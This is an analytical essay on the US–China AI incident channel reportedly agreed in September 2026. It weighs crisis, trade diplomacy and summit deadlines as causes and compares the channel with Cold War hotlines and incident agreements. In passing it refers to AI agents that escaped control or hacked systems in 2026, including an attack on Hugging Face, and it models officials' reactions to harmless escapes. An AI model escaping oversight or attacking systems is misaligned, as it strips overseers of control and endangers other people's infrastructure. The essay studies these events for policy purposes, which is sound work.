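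Exchanging test methods goes further than the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views. It might be more useful than the channel in the short run, because better tests could prevent some incidents. But it is harder to do without revealing the models' capabilities. Bessent also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese companies' access to American AI chips in overseas data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and again threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met for about an hour during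 a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

The meeting went ahead despite the chip dispute. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should do more together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control".

The most specific result on AI came from Bessent the following day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Xi's published remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but is much more general and doesn't mention armed forces.

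Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chooses and attacks a single target without a human would break the first rule but might be acceptable under the second. Without a written text, neither government can show what the other promised.

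Either version is broader than the November 2024 statement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but both presidents publicly backed that earlier statement. Bessent's account is credible evidence of what the American side took from the conversation, but weaker evidence of what Xi accepted or what Chinese commanders will do.

Human involvement would not have prevented the reported near-boarding, either, because the analyst and the commanders trusted the chatbot's mistake.

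Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council raises this problem in the VOA report. He says the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may accept whatever the machine recommends. He expects fatal AI mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", which is close to the crisis claim. But he also wants governments to work out how such an error could lead to war before one happens.

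### Whether the channel is working

By late November there was no public sign that the incident channel had opened. In his speech, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) described it as planned. Officials had not announced a test message or a person in charge.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November, and that China's commerce ministry announced this on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. If the AI incident channel had been working, the two governments would probably have said so then too. They had also promised a second session of the AI dialogue in November, and specialists expected it around the Shenzhen summit. The leaders discussed AI there, but neither government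 appears to have announced a separate session.

A two-month delay is not unusual. In 1963 the Moscow–Washington hotline opened 71 days after the two governments signed the agreement. At the same pace, the AI channel would open on about 5 December. However, the hotline's negotiators had already settled the route and the equipment when they signed. American and Chinese officials still have to agree on what to send over the AI channel, which is harder than setting up the technical line.

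The two governments' next obvious opportunity is the G20 summit in December at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, where he and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Neither government has published any plans for AI at that meeting. Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress will probably come from the two presidents' own talks.

Trade may take up much of those talks, since the tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027. According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, the presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. The plan could include the missing details on the channel, though neither government has said it will.

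### What caused the channel

Trump and Xi had agreed in May to a dialogue, before the attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents can at most explain why the two countries moved from that dialogue to a specific channel. South China Morning Post (2026) linked the May agreement to both countries' worry that people might misuse increasingly powerful systems.

The evidence that the incidents led to the channel is circumstantial. The channel was reportedly meant to deal with AI systems that hack or escape control, which closely matches what OpenAI's agents had done in July. The two governments' public remarks in May had been much vaguer, but by September both used the word "incidents" in their texts. American officials almost certainly had the attack on Hugging Face in mind when they drafted their proposal that summer. But the idea of a hotline for AI incidents was at least two years old, so they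 could have proposed one without the attack.

No official seems to have publicly linked the channel to the AI incidents of 2026. In his reported remarks on the channel, Bessent talks about transparency and misunderstanding but does not cite the Hugging Face attack or any other incident that year. Triolo and VOA's reporters made the link, but they were not in the negotiations. Kennedy, by contrast, publicly justified the 1963 hotline by citing the kind of trouble he had faced over Cuba. American officials may not have wanted to dwell on an American company's failure in front of Chinese negotiators, so their silence is only weak evidence that the incidents didn't matter.

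Trump's behaviour is stronger evidence that fear was not the main cause. He called the threat from AI a hoax six days before Bessent made the proposal. When he and Xi agreed on the channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A president who doubts a danger might still approve a precaution that demands little, especially if his advisers want it, but he would hardly be acting out of alarm.

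There is better documentary support for trade diplomacy as the explanation for the channel. Trade officials negotiated the channel during trade talks, and China's commerce ministry counted it among the results. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) also placed the first AI session under the economic consultation mechanism. The tariff truce was due to end on 10 November, and the two sides extended it by two months.

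Both presidents also wanted something to announce. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* calls the Washington summit "short on breakthroughs" and more pomp than substance. The two sides could agree to an AI channel without making concessions on tariffs or chips. An approaching summit had helped the naval negotiators in 1972 in much the same way.

Bessent's later remarks also support this explanation. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), in his November speech he presented the AI dialogue alongside the new boards for trade and investment, and called the presidents' meetings "historic in their frequency". Trade explains why the agreement came in September and why the treasury secretary negotiated it, but not why the two sides chose AI incidents as a subject.

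Deliberate attacks may partly explain why Washington wanted the channel. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report from September that American negotiators intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask AI companies in both countries to share information about threats. Criminals and other non-state groups can use American and Chinese models alike, so neither government can deal with them alone. In November Bessent complained that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. Washington would therefore have had a reason to want Beijing's help even if no agent had ever escaped from a test. But American officials don't appear to have publicly given non-state attacks as the reason for the channel.

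Competition helps explain why the agreement went no further. According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), neither country trusts the other's motives or wants to slow down. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who had earlier doubted Beijing's good faith, said after the summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thought the dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

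The incidents probably made the channel easier to propose and gave it a clearer purpose, while trade talks and a series of summits provided the opportunity. Without the incidents, the two governments would very likely still have held a dialogue on AI, and they might have agreed on a channel somewhat later. Internal American papers could settle how much the incidents contributed. If officials drafted an alert system before July, the attack on Hugging Face was at most an extra argument for it. A first draft from August would greatly strengthen the case that the attack caused the channel.

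## Whether a crisis has to come first

Trump and Xi agreed on the AI incident channel 71 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. The American and Soviet governments signed the hotline agreement 235 days after the Cuban missile crisis ended. Most of the other measures took years, although these two suggest that frightened governments can act quickly. The table pairs each measure with its most plausible trigger, even where the link is weak. The last row covers alarms that led to no known agreement.

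| Measure | Most plausible trigger | Earlier proposal | Agreement | Delay | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | Cuban missile crisis, to 28 October 1962 | From 1958; in both governments' drafts by July 1962 | 20 June 1963 | 235 days | Yes, notably in 1967 and 1973 |
| Accidents Measures Agreement | Thule crash, 21 January 1968 | American paper of December 1962, in part | 30 September 1971 | 3 years 8 months | Unclear for accidents |
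| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Walker collisions, 10–11 May 1967 | None clear; American offer of talks came in 1968 | 25 May 1972 | 5 years | Yes, with yearly reviews |
| Helsinki notices of exercises | Invasion of Czechoslovakia, August 1968 | American and Soviet proposals of 1962 | 1 August 1975 | 7 years | Yes, with omissions |
| Stockholm Document | None close | French proposal of 1978 | September 1986 | None to measure | Yes, inspections from 1987 |
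| Convention on nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Voluntary guidelines of 1984 | 26 September 1986 | 153 days | Rarely tested |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | War scare, autumn 1983 | Senators' report, earlier in 1983 | September 1987 | About 4 years | Yes, daily |
| India–Pakistan pledge on nuclear sites | Brasstacks, to February 1987 | Spoken pledge of December 1985 | 31 December 1988 | 1 year 11 months | Yes, yearly lists |
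| India–Pakistan notice of exercises | Kashmir crisis, spring 1990 | None clear, though Brasstacks had shown the need | 6 April 1991 | About 11 months | Yes, fairly reliably |
| US–China maritime consultations | Confrontation near Taiwan, March 1996 | None clear | January 1998 | 1 year 10 months | Yes, with interruptions |
| India–Pakistan nuclear hotline | Military standoff of 2002 | Promise to improve links, 1999 | June 2004 | Under 2 years | Doubtful |
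| US–China rules of conduct | Hainan collision, 1 April 2001 | US–Soviet model of 1972 | November 2014 | 13 years 7 months | Partly; risky encounters continued |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Balloon incident, February 2023 | CNAS in 2021, Kahn in 2022 | November 2024 | 1 year 9 months | No procedure to use |
| AI incident channel | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July 2026 | Ruhl in June 2024 | 25 September 2026 | 71 days | No public sign by late November |
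| No new measure known | False missile warnings, November 1979 and mid-1980 | Duties already in force since 1971 | None | – | – |

### What the delays can show

A short delay between an event and a measure is weak evidence that one caused the other, partly because the delay depends on which event one counts from. The AI channel came 133 days after Trump said that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, and a week after CNN reported that American troops had nearly boarded a Chinese ship. The CNN report almost certainly didn't lead to the channel, even though it came closer to it. Bessent proposed the channel two days after the story appeared, and officials are very unlikely to have prepared an offer to China over a weekend.

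The work may also have started before the supposed trigger, the attack on Hugging Face. Two months before the attack, just ahead of the May summit, Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry* reported that the two governments were considering regular talks on several risks, including AI models that behave unexpectedly. Bessent was already leading the American side.

An agreement can also follow an alarming event by chance more easily than it seems. If such events happen at random, on average *r* times a year, the chance that at least one falls in the *t* years before a given agreement is 1 − e^(−*rt*). With one event a year, this gives about 18 per cent for 71 days, 47 per cent for 235 days and 86 per cent for two years. With four a year, which is arguably how often they came for AI in 2026, the chance for 71 days is 54 per cent. Real events come in clusters, so these numbers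 are only illustrative.

A crisis may have led to an agreement even if the agreement came years later. India and Pakistan took four years to agree on a rule that the Brasstacks crisis had shown they needed.

### Testing the two forms of the claim

Testing the strong form of the crisis claim, that no measure is adopted without a crisis, requires deciding in advance which events count as crises. Here, an event counts if it caused or nearly caused serious harm, involved the danger that the measure addresses, and happened no more than two years before the agreement. Two years is a reasonable limit based on the work of Thomas Birkland, an American political scientist who studies how disasters affect policy. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) recalls that he has looked for an event's effects in the two years after it, though he accepts that some take much longer.

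Four of the fourteen measures clearly meet all the conditions: the 1963 hotline, the convention on nuclear accidents, and the two Indian–Pakistani agreements of 1991 and 2004. Two more, the US–China maritime consultations and the AI channel, are doubtful. The consultations followed the Taiwan confrontation closely enough, but they were about safety, and the confrontation was a deliberate show of force. The attack on Hugging Face matches the AI channel in timing and subject, but it did limited harm and came after the two governments had agreed to talk. The other eight measures fail at least one condition.

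The strong form is therefore false. The cases aren't a random sample, so four in fourteen shouldn't be read as a general rate, but the strong form allows no exceptions. Its defenders could dispute some of the eight counterexamples, such as the Biden–Xi statement, which may not count as a confidence-building measure. They could also ask for a longer limit between crisis and measure. With a limit of five years, the Thule crash would count as the crisis before the 1971 agreement, and the scare of 1983 as the one before the risk reduction centres. The Helsinki notices would still be an exception. But few five-year periods of the Cold War lacked a serious alarm, so a test with that limit could hardly distinguish cause from coincidence.

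The test already favors the claim. The fatal Ark Royal collision of November 1970, 18 months before the naval agreement, arguably meets all three conditions, even though it probably had little to do with the Soviet decision to negotiate.

The weak form of the claim, that a crisis speeds adoption, has more support where a proposal already existed, as with the hotline and the convention on nuclear accidents. In both cases, governments agreed within months of the crisis. But the bomber crash of 1968 and the Hainan collision of 2001 did not lead to quick agreement, even though a proposal or a model already existed each time.

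The quick cases all involved fear, and in each of them neither side lost much to the other by agreeing. By contrast, rules made after the Hainan collision would mainly have helped the Americans. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, also finds little relative loss in three cases of American–Soviet nuclear diplomacy from the 1950s and 1960s. He concludes that great powers cooperate on nuclear risks when they look far ahead, would find cheating hard to hide and don't expect to gain or lose relative to each other. A crisis isn't among his core conditions, although three cases are too few to rule it out.

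One of McDonnell's cases, "Open Skies", is also a confidence-building measure. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft fly over their territory to check for preparations for war. Moscow rejected the idea two weeks later. Governments in North America and Europe signed an Open Skies treaty in 1992, when the Cold War was over and much better relations made agreement possible without a crisis.

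### Alarms that led to no agreement

The table mostly leaves out alarms that led to no confidence-building measures. Judging how often crises lead to such measures also requires starting with the alarms and seeing what followed.

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American–Canadian command that watches for attacks, reported a large Soviet missile strike. A technician had put a training tape into the live system, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Six minutes later, when satellites had still detected no missiles, American leaders decided not to retaliate.

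UPI (2019) reports three more false alarms in May and June 1980, which investigators blamed on a failed computer chip and badly designed messages. During one of the false alarms, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke to a report of an attack and was about to telephone Carter when a second report corrected the first. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this incident to November 1979, while the Arms Control Association dates it to June 1980.

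No new American–Soviet measure on false warnings appears to have followed these alarms, though they should have been ideal triggers for one. They involved the danger of accidental war, and leaders on both sides knew about the first one, because the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about its "tremendous danger".

One reason may be that the Americans could fix the fault themselves. NORAD built a $16 million test facility away from its main site, according to Gizmodo, so that simulations no longer ran on the live network. Washington and Moscow also had agreements that covered part of the problem. In addition to the 1971 agreement, they had a 1976 agreement on messages about nuclear incidents, which is included in the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. In December 1979, Soviet troops invaded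 Afghanistan and relations collapsed. The false alarms are therefore weaker evidence against the crisis claim than they first appear, since there was no obvious proposal that a crisis could have helped advance.

The Berlin crisis of 1961 is a better counterexample. In October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the border in the middle of the city. The idea of a hotline was already three years old, but the two governments did not agree to set one up. Kennedy and Khrushchev had been exchanging private messages through a Soviet intelligence officer, so they may not have felt they needed one.

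Some crises make agreement harder. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States called the bombing a mistake, but China suspended military talks, including those that might have improved communication.

### Kingdon, Birkland and Nye

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, developed the best-known account of why governments suddenly take up ideas they have long ignored. In a 1984 book, he described three largely independent "streams": problems competing for attention, proposals, and politics, which includes the public mood and who holds power (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). A "policy window" opens when someone can join a problem to an available proposal while the politics are favourable. A focusing event can open a window by drawing attention to the problem.

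Kingdon's theory explains the hotline well. The proposal existed before October 1962, and the crisis made the problem it addressed urgent to the two people who could approve it. The theory also explains why Moscow ignored the American offer of naval talks in 1968, when there was a problem and a proposal but Soviet politics weren't favourable.

But Kingdon built his theory from interviews about American health and transport policy, where one government decides. A confidence-building measure needs a policy window to be open in two governments at once. For the naval talks, the window in Washington had opened by 1968, but the one in Moscow opened only in 1970. A crisis that alarms only one government, such as the reported near-boarding of the Chinese ship, is therefore a poor trigger even if it is very dangerous.

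The theory also has trouble explaining why some issues stay unchanged for so long. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's answer, the "policy monopoly", which is stable control over how people define an issue and who may deal with it. The hotline looks like an example, since it was an issue for disarmament negotiators until the missile crisis let the leaders treat it as an emergency tool.

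Birkland's main contribution is a testable definition of a potentially focusing event. Such an event is sudden, fairly rare and harmful (or reveals a possible future harm), affects a definable place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The near-boarding does not meet the last condition, because the public learned of it months later.

Visible damage also matters. According to Birkland, the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills, while the less tangible harm from the Three Mile Island accident had less effect. Kingdon also counted a policymaker's personal experience as a focusing event, but Birkland wants to leave it out. Kingdon's definition fits the 1963 hotline better, since Kennedy himself had waited for Khrushchev's letters during the missile crisis.

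DeLeo and colleagues add that accumulated experience usually creates the opportunity for policy change, and single events seldom do. This fits the incidents at sea much better than an explanation based on one decisive collision. They also warn that passing a law after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone has learned from it, and the same is true of signing an agreement.

Birkland has become more cautious about his theory. In his 2019 working paper he calls his original version "rather mechanistic" and says that an event may lead to no change. He writes that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but don't create new policies by themselves. This is close to the weak form of the crisis claim, except that an event may not even speed up change.

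Joseph Nye, a Harvard scholar and former Pentagon official, uses "learning" to mean that new knowledge gradually changes how a government understands its own interests. In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011), he calls this process "lumpy and discontinuous" because large organisations often learn from crises, which bring together many separate experiences in a dramatic way. His examples are the Berlin crises and especially the Cuban missile crisis.

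Nye also describes a slower way of learning. Two rivals who expect to keep dealing with each other may find, after many rounds, that cooperation benefits them more than cheating. Early agreements then make later ones easier, even if the rivalry continues. Unofficial meetings between experts also help. The two sides can also learn the same lesson separately and still not cooperate. By his account, Washington and Moscow reached similar views about false alarms and escalation on their own, more than two decades before formal cooperation. Nye had already found in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987) that the amount of learning differed across five areas of the nuclear relationship.

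Kingdon and Birkland explain how a problem gets attention, which may last only weeks. Nye explains why a measure such as the hotline can survive after that attention fades, but his theory is harder to test. A government that has changed its mind may sign the same text as one that sees only a passing advantage.

### The case for acting first

If governments wait for a crisis before agreeing on a confidence-building measure, they go through that crisis without it. Kennedy and Khrushchev needed a hotline in October 1962, eight months before their governments signed the agreement to set one up. As the Washington summit ended in September 2026, Kelly and colleagues argued that the United States and China need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

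Getting officials into the habit of using a channel is harder than creating one, but it addresses a worse problem. Rush Doshi, who led the Biden administration's AI negotiations with China, told Mint that a hotline had some value but that the real question was whether Chinese officials would use it. Regular calls about minor matters would make answering routine, as it is at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

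Routine contact also shows each government what normal behaviour looks like. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argues that confidence-building measures are unlikely to deter an attack, but that departures from expected behaviour can give early warning. Russia's refusal in February 2022 to explain why its troops were near Ukraine was such a warning.

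In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum on AI incidents, partly modelled on the 1998 maritime consultations. They find that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some benefit. But Beijing called off the maritime meetings in 2022, so a similar forum on AI may survive small disputes and still fail in a large one.

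War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating can become an end in itself. Officials may meet for years without agreeing on anything that would help in an emergency. One way to limit this risk is to start with something small that can grow. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* suggests a working group that begins with information sharing that requires little of either side, then moves on to closer technical and political cooperation.

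### Substitutes for a crisis

If a crisis mainly supplies attention and urgency, something less dangerous might supply them too. Keeping a draft ready is the easiest preparation, but it provides neither and only speeds up the work once governments want an agreement, as the voluntary guidelines did after Chernobyl. After the May 2026 summit, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* described work on a light but formal system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents. The plan closely resembles what Bessent proposed in September, though there is no evidence that his staff used it.

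Tabletop exercises, in which officials act out a crisis, can make the danger more real to the people who would have to manage it, but the result depends on the designers' assumptions. Nye recalls a Pentagon argument in the early 1960s in which a civilian analyst, Alain Enthoven, told an officer, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Officials who dislike the lesson of an exercise can dismiss it in much the same way. A practical failure, such as an unanswered call to the other capital, would be harder to dismiss.

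Summit deadlines have a better record. The naval agreement of 1972, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the AI channel all came at meetings between leaders who wanted something to announce. A deadline works even when a leader isn't afraid, which matters with a president who calls the AI threat a hoax. The drawback is that negotiators settle for what they can finish in time. In September 2026 they agreed on the channel but left its most difficult term, "incident", undefined.

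A demonstration of a dangerous ability may also help. Julian Gewirtz, a former Biden official, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that senior Trump administration officials had openly mocked AI safety. He links their change of mind directly to Anthropic's Mythos model, which convinced them that such abilities already existed.

Fiction has frightened at least one president. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, left him "greatly depressed". He had watched it before it was broadcast to about 100 million Americans on 20 November 1983. The film may have strengthened his wish to reassure Moscow, but he had offered confidence-building measures a year earlier, and the agreement on the risk reduction centres came almost four years later.

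Another film of 1983, *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, had a clearer effect. Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016) recounts that Reagan asked his top general, John Vessey, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey's staff found that it could, and in 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security, which he could do alone. A confidence-building measure would be harder for a film to bring about, because two governments would have to agree to it.

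### Whether fear makes stronger measures

Governments sometimes act without a crisis, but a sceptic could argue that they achieve little when they do. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons supports this, since it set up no office and required no notifications or inspections. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, writes in Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* that the simple sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He still thinks it significant because it showed that the United States and China could manage a risk together while competing.

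The June 2013 agreement between Washington and Moscow on cyber incidents was also modest. It extended the work of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to cyber crises, and Van Epps, an American army officer, called it symbolic and merely a starting point. According to War on the Rocks, President Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, so a direct link proved useful on a subject its founders had not imagined.

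Measures that followed a crisis were often weak too. The 1963 hotline didn't oblige either leader to send a message, and the convention adopted after Chernobyl lets a government keep its information confidential. The most demanding confidence-building measure in the table, the Stockholm Document, included inspections that the host couldn't refuse, and it did not result from a crisis. McDonnell argues that cooperation between great powers usually has modest results because it leaves the balance of advantage unchanged. That explanation fits these cases better than the presence or absence of fear.

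Weak measures can also become stronger. The loose rules on notices agreed at Helsinki in 1975 gave negotiators at Stockholm something to improve. The improved rules took eleven years, a long time to wait for rules on a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

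## What kind of AI event would move governments

Most AI accidents that governments hear about will probably cause limited harm, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Officials can take such an event as a warning or as proof that the danger is manageable. Research on near-misses in other fields suggests that people often feel reassured by them, so a small scare may be less likely to lead to an agreement than some hope.

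### When luck looks like success

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's decisions led to a successful mission in one version, a failure in another and a near-miss in a third, where luck helped prevent failure. People rated the manager in the near-miss version about as highly as the successful one, and both above the one who failed.

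In a second set of experiments, people who knew about a near-miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. An official might likewise worry less after a near-miss without changing the risk figure in a briefing paper.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios about a home in the path of a hurricane, a cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People underestimated the next danger and took more risks when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but not when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

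Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes "resilient" near-misses from "vulnerable" ones. After a resilient near-miss, such as a storm that leaves a house untouched, the owner may conclude that the house is safe. If the same storm drops a tree on the neighbour's car, the near-miss is a vulnerable one, and the owner can more easily imagine the tree hitting the house.

Even a vulnerable near-miss doesn't seem to make people unusually careful. In this research, people who had heard about one took precautions about as often as people who had heard of no near-miss. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports that people took fewer precautions after hearing of a harmless near-miss, apparently because it made them more optimistic, but not after hearing of one with visible damage. Seeing how close a disaster came may therefore keep people from feeling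 falsely safe without making them feel much urgency.

Professional experience offers limited protection against this effect. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reported a similar effect, and a Newswise press release says that it appeared among risk experts as well as the general public.

These were individuals responding to hypothetical choices, mostly about storms and spacecraft. Governments have specialist staff and more time, and a confidence-building measure needs two governments. Dillon notes that researchers still need to study which interpretation prevails when some members of a group have had a resilient near-miss and others a vulnerable one. Rival governments face a similar problem. American officers could view the reported near-boarding of a Chinese ship as a mistake they caught in time, while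 Chinese officers would be more likely to notice how close the troops came.

Feeling safer after a near-miss can also be reasonable. The yearly risk of disaster is the number of dangerous episodes in a year multiplied by the chance that each ends badly, and a near-miss is evidence about both. Officials with no idea how often an escaped AI agent would cause a disaster might start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* escapes without a disaster, their estimate of the chance that the next one ends badly would fall to 1/(*n* + 2).

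The first harmless escape therefore lowers that chance from 1/2 to 1/3. But if it also raises the officials' estimate of how often agents escape from once in 20 years to once in five, the yearly risk rises from 1/40 to 1/15. The eleventh harmless escape lowers the chance from 1/12 to 1/13 and adds little information about the frequency, so officials could reasonably feel slightly reassured. On this simple model, early near-misses should alarm governments more than later ones. But the model assumes that the agents stay the same. AI agents are improving quickly, so a harmless escape by last year's agent is weak evidence about this year's.

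### Near-misses that leaders never hear about

Organisations may also hide near-misses or explain them away. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied this problem in the American nuclear forces for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared two theories. One held that good organisations can make dangerous technology very safe through training, backup systems and learning from mistakes. The other held that accidents are unavoidable in complicated systems where one fault quickly leads to another. Sagan found so many near-misses, and so little learning from them, that he mostly sided with the second theory.

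One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered a different alarm, which sent pilots running to their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer had to drive towards the planes to stop them from taking off.

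According to Sagan, people close to such events often had reasons to keep quiet, since their superiors might blame them. Commanders who did hear of an incident could present it as evidence that the safeguards had worked. Secrecy kept other units from learning about it. Dillon and Tinsley's participants made the same mistake of treating an incident as evidence of safety, but the officers also had careers to protect.

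According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Can't Trust Gov. Figures About Nuke Close Calls* (2023), the Pentagon's list of nuclear weapons accidents contains errors and leaves out important events. Because the Pentagon defines such accidents loosely, there may be hundreds more.

Leaders can encourage staff to report near-misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Peter Madsen's study of two decades of unmanned NASA flights, which found that staff were more likely to report near-misses when the agency put safety above other goals. This suggests that a president who calls the AI threat a hoax is less likely to hear about the next AI near-miss.

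### Which features matter

The historical cases and these experiments suggest that an AI event is more likely to produce a confidence-building measure if it has a known cause, threatens both rivals, involves their leaders, becomes public and has a readily available remedy. The evidence is much better for some of these features than for others.

The cases best support the idea that governments are more likely to act when an event reveals a risk to both rivals. The naval rules of 1972 protected both fleets, while rules after the Hainan collision of 2001 would mainly have helped the Americans. There is also good support for the idea that having a remedy ready matters, but mainly because it helps governments act quickly, and the model available in 2001 didn't help.

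There is moderate evidence that leaders' personal involvement helps move governments. Kennedy's trouble with slow letters seems to have changed his mind about a direct link. Madsen's findings support the narrower point that leaders influence which warnings reach them. But naval officers did much of the work on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, so a leader's fear is not essential.

The idea that a known cause helps bring about an agreement is largely conjecture. Governments can hardly choose a remedy without knowing the cause, but knowing it can also let one government fix the fault alone, as the United States did after the false missile warning of 1979. An agreement should therefore be more likely when neither side can remove the cause by itself.

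Of the features that might make an AI event move governments, public knowledge has the weakest evidence behind it. It put pressure on governments after Chernobyl, but a few officials can agree on a hotline without it. Publicity may make agreement harder if each government feels that it can't admit fault in public. The dispute over an apology after the Hainan collision can be read this way.

The experiments also suggest adding visible harm to the list, because damage nearby seems to stop people from taking comfort in their luck. Nobody has tested all these features together, and there are too few agreements to say how much each one matters.

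### Four possible events

| Event | Features likely present | Features likely missing | Most likely measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clash between autonomous military systems | Risk to both sides; draft rules | Deaths; leaders' attention; an agreed cause | Rules of conduct for uncrewed ships and aircraft |
| AI-run cyberattack blamed on the wrong state | Risk to both sides; leaders' attention; publicity | A known cause in the first days | Consultation and exchange of evidence |
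| AI agent that damages infrastructure abroad | Visible harm; publicity; a model in the nuclear accident convention | An equal risk to both sides, at least for now | A duty to notify |
| False warning from an AI system in a nuclear crisis | Extreme danger; leaders' attention | Public knowledge; the rival's knowledge | Notice of missile launches and unexplained warnings |

A clash between drones is the easiest of the four events to imagine, but it may also be the easiest for governments to ignore. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. In June 2019 Iranian forces shot down a large American surveillance drone. Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Neither of these incidents led to common rules,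 nor did the Russian collision with an American drone in 2023.

The lack of a crew makes escalation less likely, but it also removes much of the pressure for an agreement. A series of clashes, or one that killed sailors on a nearby ship, would create more pressure. The two navies could then adapt the rules they already have. A dispute over the cause might delay that work, because neither navy would want to show the other how its machines make decisions.

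If an AI agent damaged a power grid or a hospital network abroad, the affected government would want to know why nobody had warned it. The obvious measure is a duty to notify other states, like the one adopted after Chernobyl. An earlier case suggests that agreeing on such a duty could take a long time. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, fell out of control and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. A liability treaty already existed, and the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million in 1981. But the United Nations did not adopt principles on nuclear power in space, including notice of dangerous re-entries, until 1992.

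A duty to notify would currently fall mainly on American companies, because nearly all the known escapes of 2026 involved their models. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, recounts that Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating. The Chinese government might welcome a duty that made American companies report their failures, but it would probably take its own obligations more seriously after a Chinese agent had caused harm.

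A false warning from an AI system in a nuclear crisis would be the most dangerous of the four events and the easiest to hide. The government that received it would have strong military reasons to keep it secret, and its rival might never learn of it. Sagan's findings apply most directly to this event. If both sides did learn of the warning, they could make an agreement like the American–Soviet one of 1971, which covers unidentified objects on warning systems and planned missile launches.

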